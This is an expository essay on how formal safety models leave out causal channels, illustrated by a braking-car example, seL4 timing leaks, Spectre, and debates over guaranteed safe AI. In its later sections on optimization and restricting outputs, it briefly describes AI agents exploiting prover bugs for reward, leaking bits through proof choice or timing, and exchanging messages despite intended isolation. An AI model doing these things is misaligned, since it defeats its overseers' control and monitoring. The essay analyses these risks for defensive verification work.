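A model can have the right variables, small enough cells and short enough time steps, and still leave out something that acts on them. Suppose the car from the earlier examples begins braking 26 m from the obstacle and should stop with 1 m to spare. When it has slowed to 10 m/s, a truck bumps it from behind and raises its speed to 12 m/s. The obstacle is now 7.25 m away and the car needs 9 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s. The brakes worked as stated and the readings were correct, but in the model only braking can change the car's speed.

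### The closure assumption

The closure assumption is that nothing affects the modeled variables except through the modeled transitions. Almost every transition function depends on it. The Lean function `step` computes the next state only from the current one, so it implicitly excludes outside influences such as trucks and gusts of wind.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described part of this problem in logical theories of action. If a theory contains only the rule that braking lowers the speed, it doesn't imply that the car's color stays the same. They pointed out that such theories need extra axioms, now called frame axioms, for what an action leaves unchanged. The axiom `f_constant` is a frame axiom, since it kept road friction at its old value in the enlarged car model.

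Frame axioms are stated assumptions, so a dependency tool can list them. But they cover only the actions in the theory, so a complete set for cruising and braking would not mention the truck. To rule out the truck, the modeler would need an axiom such as "the speed changes only when the car brakes", and a reviewer who read it could ask what happens if the car is hit from behind. `step` rules out the truck without any such axiom.

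In a causal graph, points stand for variables and arrows for direct influences. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence, whereas an influence shown by an arrow may be negligible. A graph with 20 variables has 190 pairs. If the modeler connects 30 of them, the model assumes that neither variable directly affects the other in each of the remaining 160. Those assumptions are harder for a reviewer to notice than the 30 arrows.

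Readers of a causal graph usually assume that its variables have no hidden common causes. If something outside the graph influences two of its variables, they can vary together even though no path in the graph connects them. Some notations mark a suspected hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow between the two variables, and in those notations leaving out the arrow means assuming there is no such cause.

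### Shared causes

Suppose the car starts braking 42 m from an obstacle so that it can stop on a wet road, and its sensor usually detects obstacles at that distance but sometimes only at 35 m. The car still stops in time if only the road is wet, or if only the sensor range is reduced, because it needs just 25 m on a dry road. If the road is wet and the range is reduced, it hits the obstacle at 7 m/s or more. If each condition holds 10% of the time, a model that treats them as independent predicts that they coincide 1% of the time, but if rain causes both, they coincide 10% of the time.

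The effect is larger for rare failures. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which fails with probability 10⁻³, and either one is enough to detect the obstacle. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail with probability 10⁻⁶. Now add a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, that disables both with probability 10⁻⁴:

P(both fail) = 10⁻⁴ + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

This is roughly a hundred times the original figure. Adding a third sensor on the same power supply would lower the real probability of total failure by only about 1%, although in the model without the shared cause it would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹.

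Testing each sensor alone is unlikely to reveal the shared cause, because it raises each sensor's failure rate only from 0.0010 to about 0.0011. An engineer who tests both together needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure, and the trials must include the conditions that trigger it. Without evidence of independence, the individual rates support only a much weaker bound of about 10⁻³ on joint failure, since both sensors can't fail together more often than either one fails.

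Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain how redundancy can strengthen a safety assessment if the failures are independent. Their examples are object detection with different sensors, such as cameras and radar, and a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. Independence is plausible for some hardware faults, but less so for models trained on similar data, which may well fail on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that when a world model predicts the future and also chooses or scores actions, shared representations and data can make both parts fail together. They add that when one model evaluates another, the value of the evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is.

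### Channels below the model's level

A model of a computer usually describes what programs compute and leaves out much of the physics. The operating system kernel seL4 is a well-documented example. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, and seL4 can divide a machine into partitions to keep one partition's secrets from programs in another. *seL4*, a 2013 paper by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce this separation. Roughly, this means that changing only the secrets in one partition changes nothing that programs in the other can observe.

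The proof assumes that all user programs are malicious and work together, that they know the code and configuration of the whole system, and that they may run any instruction or make any kernel call. The team also used the proof to find every place where certain kernel features would leak information, including some that were not obvious. For example, deleting an access right could have effects visible to a program in another partition. The team excluded these leaks by restricting how users may configure the kernel.

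But even this attacker can use only the channels in the model. The model covers what the machine stores and the order of events, but not the hardware's detailed timing. Murray and colleagues described one timing channel themselves. The kernel ignores interrupts while it handles a call, so a program that makes a call just before its turn ends slightly delays the start of the next partition.

Other timing channels come from caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. One program's use of a cache changes how long another program's memory accesses take. A program that knows a secret can signal it by varying its memory use while a second program times its own accesses. In a model without timing, the second program reads the same values whatever the secret is, so no information appears to pass.

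Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, let an attacker work out data that it has no permission to read. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but some side effects remain, and the attacker can use them to infer the data. The flaws affected almost all x86 processors of the previous two decades. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, reported in *Crisis* that Meltdown affected seL4 too. User programs could also use Spectre to attack the kernel, a problem the group expected to fix easily, and to attack each other.

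Murray and colleagues wrote that timing was outside seL4's formal model and therefore outside the proof that secrets don't leak. They doubted that anyone could fully eliminate timing channels on ordinary modern hardware. The project's public list, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the assumption that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, followed by "We know this not to be the case." The proof therefore covers only the channels represented in the model.

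This entry is a closure assumption stated in plain English. It is harder to check than most of the others because nothing in the system lists the missing channels, whereas a reviewer can check the assumption that some 340 lines of assembly code are correct by reading them. The entry on virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory, describes a similar problem. The machine-checked proof does not ensure that the developers found every necessary condition there, so users have to trust that they did.

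The assumption about information channels applies only to confidentiality. The proofs that the kernel behaves as specified, and that no program changes data without permission, don't need it. But as Trustworthy Systems points out, someone who can read data without permission may then be able to change it. For example, a thief who reads a password can log in, and the model would count every change the thief then makes as authorized.

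Physical effects can also change data directly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They cite work on RowHammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in a neighboring row.

Once people know about a channel, they can try to add it to the model. In *A Formal Approach to Secure Speculation*, Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019) did this for speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions it guesses will be needed. They point out that attacks like Spectre combine several side channels to leak more than those channels would separately, so a reviewer who examines each channel on its own could still miss the leak.

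*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an ongoing effort to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks. The effort relies on a new contract between hardware and software. For every hidden part of the processor's state that can affect timing, the hardware must let the kernel either divide it between programs or reset it when switching from one to another. Every switch must also take as long as the worst case, so that its length reveals nothing.

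Verifiers can use the contract without modeling every cache in detail, so it works like the earlier premise that the car always slows at 8 m/s² or more. An earlier software method needed that detail, and the team found the method infeasible to verify. The x86 and Arm processors the team had tested could not reset many of the hidden parts, but a newer research platform, developed with ETH Zürich, can. The contract concerns only timing, so it doesn't cover a spy who measures the processor's power use.

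### Feedback through people

People notice what a system does and may change their behavior in response. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles in testing without needing intervention. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but this may stop being true if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

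In the formal world model, other drivers' next moves can depend only on the current state and action. Real drivers also respond to what they have learned over months about the car's policy. Unless the state records what they have learned, the model leaves out this influence. Allowing drivers a set of possible behaviors would help, but someone still has to choose which behaviors to include.

A safety guarantee could change people's behavior in a way that undermines it. If drivers learn that a car always yields, they have less reason to wait for it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) cited a game-theoretic argument to this effect in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* and looked for evidence in recordings by Waymo's automated cars. They compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human-driven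 car. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of human-driven cars.

A two-meter difference in the gap between two cars can determine whether the one behind stops in time. Suppose a car cuts in at 20 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the car behind is also traveling at 20 m/s and takes 0.45 seconds to respond, it needs a gap of 9 m. With a gap of 9.57 m it stops in time, but with 7.58 m it hits the car ahead while going 3.6 m/s faster.

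The evidence for more danger is mixed, however. Gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% of cases against 14.4%. The recordings cover behavior toward two kinds of vehicle, but individual drivers weren't tracked over time, so there is no way to tell from them whether anyone's driving changed. The cars' locations and speeds could explain part of the difference, although Alhuraish and colleagues found a similar difference among cases at similar speeds.

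Experiments reviewed in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) found that people also follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Ma and Zhang's *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022) reports a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, in which aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to behave aggressively toward automated cars.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no such adaptation in a simulator experiment, reported in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*. In the experiment, 63 people drove on a motorway where the share of automated trucks ranged from 20% to 80%. As the share rose, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and they were behind trucks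 more often, but their gaps behind each type of vehicle stayed the same.

A model with a single distribution of gaps would have been wrong for most proportions of trucks, even though no driver had changed habits. Each session lasted about an hour, so the experiment could not detect habits that take months to form.

People who operate a system also adapt to it, sometimes for the better. Some drivers interviewed in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said Tesla's Autopilot had made them calmer and less inclined to speed. These are self-reports, but they suggest that an influence left out of a model is not always harmful.

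Leaving out an AI system's influence on its operator matters more when a safety argument relies on the operator as a check. Suppose the system gives a dangerous recommendation once in a thousand cases, and the operator catches 95% of them. Then 5 in 100,000 recommendations are dangerous and get through. If a long series of good recommendations makes the operator less careful, so that only half of the dangerous ones are caught, 50 in 100,000 get through. The system's explanations can also pass its errors on to the operator. If it misreads a medical scan and then describes the scan to the operator, the same misreading can lead both to the wrong answer.

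### Why optimization can make an omission worse

So far, most of the omitted influences have arisen by accident. They may matter more when a capable optimizer, a system that searches for the best way to reach an objective, acts inside the modeled system. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model leaves out a channel through which some plans cause harm.
2. A verifier that uses this model can't reject a plan because of that channel.
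3. Chance events rarely open the channel.
4. A capable optimizer compares many plans and picks the one that best serves its objective.
5. If the best plan it finds uses the channel, it will pick that plan, however rare such plans are.

Suppose a million plans pass verification, and the one that scores highest causes harm through a causal channel the model omits. A system that picks plans at random will choose it once in a million times. A system that samples 10,000 different plans and picks the best will choose it 1% of the time, and one that searches all million will always choose it. A failure rate measured under ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often a system that searches will cause harm.

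The argument works only if the harmful plan scores well. When plans are scored on early arrival, seeking out trucks that ram cars doesn't improve the score, but taking an icy shortcut does if the model treats it as an ordinary road.

A planner can favor icy routes when its model leaves out ice. Wang and colleagues note that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If ten routes are equally good in reality, the one with the best predicted score is the one the model overrates most.

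A planner that searches only the verifier's model can't deliberately use a causal channel missing from that model. If the model omits ice, for example, the planner can't seek out an icy road, though it can still end up on one. A system that learns by trial and error in the world, or that knows things the verifier's model omits, does not have this limit.

Spectre offers some evidence that a channel left out of a model can go unnoticed until someone looks for it. The affected processors had been in use for many years before people looking for leaks found it, and ordinary programs were unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that exchanged messages even though their developer had meant to isolate them.

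Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires good predictions of the world. If such an AI is possible, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This gives some reason to expect better models, but a verifier needs a model that covers every route to harm, while an AI carrying out a harmful plan needs accurate predictions about only one route to its goal.

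Proofs are still useful against an optimizer. A valid proof about the modeled channels holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is, as the seL4 proof does for malicious programs. Closing those channels removes many harmful plans, and some optimizers may find no others. But if a harmful plan remains, it must exploit something the model omits or gets wrong, so the optimizer's search makes those omissions and errors more important.

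### Restricting what the system can do

A designer can make the closure assumption easier to defend by giving the system fewer ways to act on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that trains only on mathematics and computer science, interacts only with a theorem prover, and can only add formal facts to a library. They argue that none of its actions would meaningfully influence the real world, and that its lack of other knowledge would limit its potential to seek power. More generally, they want a verifier to approve every output before the AI system can affect the world.

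This is a good reply, because a model of such an agent needs no roads, weather or other drivers. The designer no longer has to show that the model includes every influence on traffic, only that nothing leaves the machine except approved proofs. The work on seL4 suggests how difficult even that can be. The time the agent takes to produce a proof can carry information, and so can its choice among equivalent proofs. If a theorem has 1,024 acceptable proofs, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits. To limit these leaks, the designer could release results only at fixed times, and either rewrite each proof in a standard form or report only that a proof exists.

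The prover is also part of the boundary. An agent that is rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to find bugs like the Lean kernel flaw mentioned earlier, since exploiting one would be easier than proving hard theorems. Even correct proofs affect the world through the people who use them, for example when an engineer installs braking software because the agent proved a theorem about it.

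Many useful systems can't work with such narrow outputs. A self-driving car, for example, has to steer and brake. But a designer can still limit its actions so that omitted influences do less damage. If the braking car is limited to 5 m/s and keeps its 27 m threshold, it stops in time even when its brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s². Cars can brake at least that hard on wet roads and many icy ones, so the model doesn't need a variable for either. However, every trip takes four times as long as it would at 20 m/s.

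## Can uncertainty and caution cover what a model leaves out?

A modeler can build uncertainty into the model instead of restricting what the system can do. The guarantee then allows for things the modeler doesn't know. Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI disagree about how much this can cover, and their disagreement begins with what a world model achieves.

### Does a world model make assumptions explicit?

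Dalrymple and colleagues claim that any safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A developer who relies on testing also makes the strong assumption that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, but may never write it down.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a tool for testing programs on random inputs, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objected that a world model only replaces the problem of showing directly that the system is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

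Hatfield-Dodds added that reality is also partly unknown. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove their products safe for humans. He thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in the comments on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), that he and Tegmark had meant that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would be provably unable to make any others. The specification then covers what the machine makes rather than how its products affect people, so the proof needs no model of the human body. The board must still judge which sequences are safe, but it can study them one at a time.

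Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann quotes, argues that guarantees about the physical world require both rules for how things change and detailed data on the initial conditions, the state of the relevant parts of the world at the start. He points out that the proof for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only whether its software would run as designed, not the landing.

Ammann, a coauthor of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself, and that limit may be all the safety proof needs. Such a model doesn't need complete initial conditions either. She mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between ball and rubber was the hardest part to model, but an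 approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot only loses a point when it misjudges the rubber, so the example is weak evidence about systems whose first mistake could be a disaster.

Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. He also complained that supporters talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach can work, and about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann does limit the approach to domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. She answers that securing infrastructure would reduce the damage that a hostile AI or person could do. That is a good reason to do the work, but it is less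 than a guarantee about the AI system itself.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks monitoring a system for anomalies is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. The second claim seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model fits the system, and a run-time monitor checks whether it still does.

The best argument for explicitness came from another commenter, who works on the approach. If every part of a system and every connection between parts has a guarantee, errors can remain only in the gap between the world and the model or the gap between the world and the specification. Moving a problem can therefore be progress, because if the braking car crashes despite a valid proof, engineers know where to look. But modeling makes explicit only what is included in the model. Threat modeling has the same weakness, since a list of threats includes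 rain only if somebody thinks of it.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels. The last column below shows how a wet road could still go unnoticed at each level in the braking car example.

| Level | What serves as the world model | How a wet road could escape notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | All the data come from dry roads |
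| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | All the data come from dry roads, and nobody can read the simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | The human-made models leave out wet roads too |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts check only the variables they find there |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A premise wrongly states that the road is dry |
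| 5 | Nothing; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | It can't, but few specifications qualify |

A system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Omissions are harder to overlook at the table's higher levels, but levels 4 and 5 are the hardest to reach.

### Allowing a set of behaviors

A nondeterministic model allows a set of possible next states without giving them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behavior, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly.

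If the braking car's model allows any deceleration from 5 to 9 m/s² at each step, the program has to brake at 42 m, as it did earlier to allow for wet roads. On a dry road, the car then stops 15 to 17 m short of the obstacle. If the modeler lowers the minimum deceleration to 1 m/s² to cover ice as well, the car has to start braking at 202 m. If the minimum is zero, no threshold works, and the verifier rejects every program that lets the car move. Someone therefore has to use knowledge of roads to choose the minimum.

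Nondeterminism can cover causes that nobody listed, provided they act through a variable in the model. If the model also allows the car's speed to jump by up to 2 m/s once at any moment, a threshold of about 51 m is enough. The modeler may have added this jump to represent gusts of wind, but the proof also covers the truck that bumped the car from behind.

Uncertainty and caution can't cover some other omissions. A dog that runs into the road can reduce the distance to the nearest obstacle from 100 m to 5 m in an instant. No program is safe in a model that allows any such drop, but a model that forbids it leaves out the dog. Caution about one outcome can also increase the risk of another. A car that starts braking at 42 m on a dry road may surprise the driver behind, who expects it to brake much later. Verification can't reveal this risk because the model doesn't include the driver behind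 and the specification covers only the obstacle ahead.

Ammann gives a more ambitious example. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it counts as harmless. This check is cautious enough that, as she notes, it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. But it covers only the listed proteins and one route to harm, so a virus that destroys crops could pass.

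Modelers find it especially hard to choose the set of possible behaviors for people. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology. Another suggested interpreting her proposal to mean that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but added that nobody knows a good value for that number. On the LessWrong page about the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter argued that caution helps little in general, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. A model of software, for example, would have to distinguish code that exploits unknown security flaws from safe code. Allowing every possible effect of every program would make the guarantee useless, so a cautious modeler would still have to make that distinction.

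### Averaging over several models

A modeler who isn't sure which model is right can keep several and give each a probability. Bayesian inference updates those probabilities as data come in. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and that Bayesian inference solves this in theory. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, but they describe approximations that get closer to the exact answer as computation increases.

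Suppose engineers test the car on dry roads and end up with three candidate models, in which the brakes deliver 7, 8 or 9 m/s². They design for the worst case, 7 m/s², where the car needs 28.6 m to stop. With the usual 2 m added for the gap between checks, the program brakes at 30.6 m. The car never hits the obstacle in any of the three models, so the calculated chance of a collision is zero whatever probabilities the engineers give them. On a wet road, where the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 9.7 to 10.7 m/s.

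More computation wouldn't help, because it would only make the probabilities of these three candidates more accurate. Even a measurement on the wet road can mislead. Suppose the three models are equally likely at first, and measurements scatter around the true deceleration in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The engineers measure 5 m/s². All three models make this reading very unlikely, but Bayes' rule updates their probabilities only relative to one another. The 7 m/s² model comes closest to the reading, so its probability rises from 33% to more than 99.99%.

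A larger collection of models would help if it included one in which wet roads reduce braking. Data from dry roads can't distinguish that model from one in which the brakes always deliver 8 m/s², so its probability stays at the value the engineers first assigned. If they gave it 10%, it stays at 10%, and the verifier still takes wet roads into account.

Imprecise probability goes further by using a set of distributions instead of one. An engineer who doesn't know how often the road is wet could allow any probability from 0 to 30%, and the verifier would use the worst case. The program that brakes at 27 m always crashes on a wet road, so its chance of a collision would be at most 30%. This is more honest than picking 10% without evidence. Ammann wants world models to handle both ordinary probability and this kind of ignorance, and the British government's Safeguarded AI program is funding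 work on a modeling language for this purpose.

But a set of distributions over the same three candidates still gives a collision probability of zero. The engineers could reserve up to 5% for "something else" and assume that the car always crashes in that case. The chance of a collision is then at most 5%, whatever the models left out. This works only if 5% is high enough, and the engineers can't determine that from the three models.

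### The probability that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such doubts. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model. If the model is right at every step, the proof applies to the real run. The system is therefore safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.37. For the braking car, 1,000 steps are 100 seconds of driving, so an error-free proof in a model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees only about a 37% chance of getting through those 100 seconds.

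The formula holds if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could be spread so that every run contains exactly one. The guaranteed probability of an error-free run is then only 1 − nε, which here is zero.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic. An error in the model needn't cause a collision, and errors often cluster. If the model is wrong all day on one day in a thousand and right on all others, the chance of an error at any step is still 0.001, but 99.9% of runs contain none.

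The harder problem is finding a value for ε. Testing measures how often the model fails under the test conditions, and the earlier calculation showed that 300 hours of testing in dry weather tell us little about rain. A wider model that includes rain can provide a figure for rain, but it leaves out other things.

*A list of core AI safety problems*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concedes that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence will cause a catastrophe. It instead proposes guaranteed bounds on the probability, using stochastic model checking, which computes how likely an outcome is in a probabilistic model. A commenter doubted that this is feasible even in principle. If it is, the bounds still depend on the model, so they can't replace ε.

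Track records are a more promising source for ε. If engineers found that 3 of 100 comparable verified systems had models that left out something that mattered, they could start from 3% for the next one. This figure includes omissions that nobody foresaw. But it applies to a whole model and not to a single step, it counts only omissions that somebody noticed, and for a new kind of AI system there may be nothing comparable. A system that searches for plans can also find a model's weak points far more often than ordinary use did. In practice ε would be a judgment from outside the model. It is still worth writing down because it shows when further work on the proof is pointless, as it is at ε = 0.001, where nearly all the remaining doubt is about the model.

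### Deriving the model from physics

Developers could limit omissions by starting from a model that leaves out as little as possible. At level 4, they would prove that the world model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics is unfinished, but argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also require the system to stay within the domain where the theories hold.

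Omohundro, another of the paper's coauthors, argues that engineers already do something similar. Every discipline has models that simplify the world enough to make its problems solvable, and chip designers follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. The RowHammer attacks mentioned earlier show that such guarantees can fail when someone attacks the hardware. Omohundro accepts that protecting against physical attacks requires modeling both the device and the attacker, which goes beyond today's common practice.

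Physics is an attractive starting point because its laws cover trucks, puddles and dogs alike, so a modeler who uses them doesn't have to remember that water reduces friction. But the modeler can't learn from those laws alone whether it rained this morning. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, noting that a molecule's toxicity, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. They propose to infer such facts from data, with suitable caution.

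For the braking car, the verifier would have to consider every arrangement of matter that fits the sensor readings. Some of these have ice on the road or a truck about to hit the car, so the proof fails. The modeler then has to add premises, such as that the road is dry and that no other vehicle is near. Even the boundary of the scene needs a premise, because light travels nearly 750,000 km in the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop. The laws of physics alone therefore allow anything out to well beyond the moon to affect the outcome.

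This improves on the original model. If the modeler forgets about ice, the proof now fails, and the modeler may be able to trace the failure to the icy road. Once the modeler adds a premise to exclude ice, a dependency tool can list that premise. Dickson's objection about initial conditions is weaker here, because the proof needs only limits on those conditions, not a complete record of them. But somebody still has to establish that the limits hold on the actual road.

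One large obstacle is the amount of computation, which Dalrymple and colleagues call immense. They hope to reduce it by stacking approximate models, the way science describes a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms, but each layer needs its own proof. The other large obstacle is that the laws of physics don't include terms like "collision" and "harm", so somebody has to define which arrangements of particles count as a person being hurt. That definition can leave things out, as a model can.

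### Specifications that hold in every world

At level 5 there is no world model, because the system has to meet the specification in all possible worlds. Specifications about inputs and outputs can qualify. For example, the car's program must command braking whenever the reading is 27 m or less, a DNA machine must accept only sequences on an approved list, and a theorem prover must release only theorems with valid proofs.

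No program that lets the car move can guarantee that "the car does not hit the obstacle" in every possible world, because in some world a truck pushes the car into the obstacle from behind. Adding the condition "if the car moves as the model describes" makes the claim true in every world, but it is useful only in worlds where the car does move that way.

Even the specifications that qualify depend on the computer executing the program as written, and they cover only the outputs they mention. To guard against an AI system that hides messages in its answers, Ammann suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is both correct and the only correct one. The system can then choose only between giving the answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that response times and energy use could convey more, so the one-bit limit depends on a closure assumption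 that the machine has no other channels.

### Unawareness in a state space

Economists have studied a related problem, how to describe someone who has never thought of a possibility. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that the usual kind of model can't do this if it meets certain conditions. Whether this also means that a model can't allow for its own omissions depends on exactly what the theorem shows.

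Let Ω be the set of all states. An event is a set of states, so "the road is wet" is the set of all states with a wet road. For an event E, K(E) is the set of states in which an agent knows that E is true, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. The sign ¬ means "not", and ∅ is the empty set. The axioms are:

1. Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)).
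2. KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. K(U(E)) = ∅.
3. AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
4. Necessitation: she always knows whatever is true in every state. K(Ω) = Ω.

The proof takes four steps. By AU introspection, any state in U(E) is also in U(U(E)). By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), the state is also in ¬K(¬K(U(E))). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω and the state is in ¬K(Ω). But by necessitation, ¬K(Ω) is empty. So no state is in U(E), and the agent is never unaware of anything.

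The axioms conflict in a small model with the same structure as an example in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024). A driver has a gauge for wet roads. In state *a* it reads "wet", in state *b* it reads "dry", and in both she knows the reading. In state *c* the gauge is dead, she doesn't notice, and she can't rule out any of the three states. Let E be the event that the gauge reads "wet". In *c* she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it, because for all she knows she is in *a*. So by the usual definition she is unaware of E in *c*, and only there. AU introspection then requires her to be unaware of the event {*c*} as well. But in every state she doesn't know that she is in *c*, so by necessitation she always knows that she doesn't know it. She therefore isn't unaware of {*c*}, and the axiom fails.

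Several researchers reject one of the axioms. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with genuine unawareness violates necessitation, and proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness. In a state space, "the road is wet or not wet" and "the car is moving or not moving" are the same event, because both are true in every state. Someone who knows one therefore knows the other, even if she has never heard of wet roads. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem doesn't show what its paper's title claims. According to *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), Fritz and Lederman require the three axioms about unawareness only in a selected set of states, and prove that unawareness is then possible.

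For safety proofs, the theorem implies less than its title suggests. It is about an agent described inside a model, and the braking car's model contains no such agent. The theorem does count against the idea that an AI system could use a standard state space to represent what its own world model omits. If the system's knowledge meets the axioms, it is aware of every event in that space. The 5% reserved for "something else" doesn't represent unawareness in this sense, because the engineers know about that event and have given it a probability. The theorem doesn't show that every model leaves out something important, that a modeler can't add friction, or that any particular guarantee is false.

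Rejecting an axiom doesn't help a modeler find an omission, because whoever writes down a state space has already thought of every variable in it. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) introduced a generalized model that allows unawareness, with several state spaces, some of which have a richer vocabulary than others. A reviewer whose vocabulary includes friction can use such a model to describe a designer whose vocabulary doesn't, but the designer can't use it to discover that friction is missing.

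### A claim that verification is impossible

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no algorithm can reliably certify a truly general AI system as safe and keep it certified as it modifies itself. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used AI models to help structure and edit it, so its new results need independent checking.

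One of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments concerns a verifier with a restricted observational vocabulary, meaning that it can describe only some of what happens. He calls a limited verification method faithful if it doesn't arbitrarily reject correct evidence. He claims that for every faithful method, a system could develop in such a way that the method certifies it at every stage while it keeps violating the safety property.

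A claim of this kind is plausible for missing vocabulary and doesn't need advanced mathematics. Suppose a verifier records only when the program commands braking. A run where the car stops safely on a dry road can produce the same record as one where it crashes on a wet road, so a verifier that accepts the first must also accept the second. This argument shows that an undetectable failure exists, but not how likely it is or which word the vocabulary lacks.

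The broader conclusion goes further than the classical theorems behind it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A designer can still write one particular program together with a proof, as with the braking car, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can be verified at a given moment. For a system that modifies itself, Omohundro's idea of a gatekeeper suggests letting no new version run unless it comes with a proof that a simple checker accepts. The checker would reject some safe versions because nobody had found a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts methods like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, but safety engineers often accept that some safe systems will be rejected.

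His framework also defines an alignment property as a set of functions from inputs to outputs, so even an algorithm that could decide every question about the program could not determine how well the brakes grip in the rain.

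## Recording and reviewing modeling choices

It usually takes someone other than the designer to notice what a model leaves out. That person first has to be able to find and understand the modeling choices. A modeling choice is inspectable if a competent outsider can do three things:

1. find the choice
2. see what it presumes about the world
3. learn which guarantee would fail without that condition

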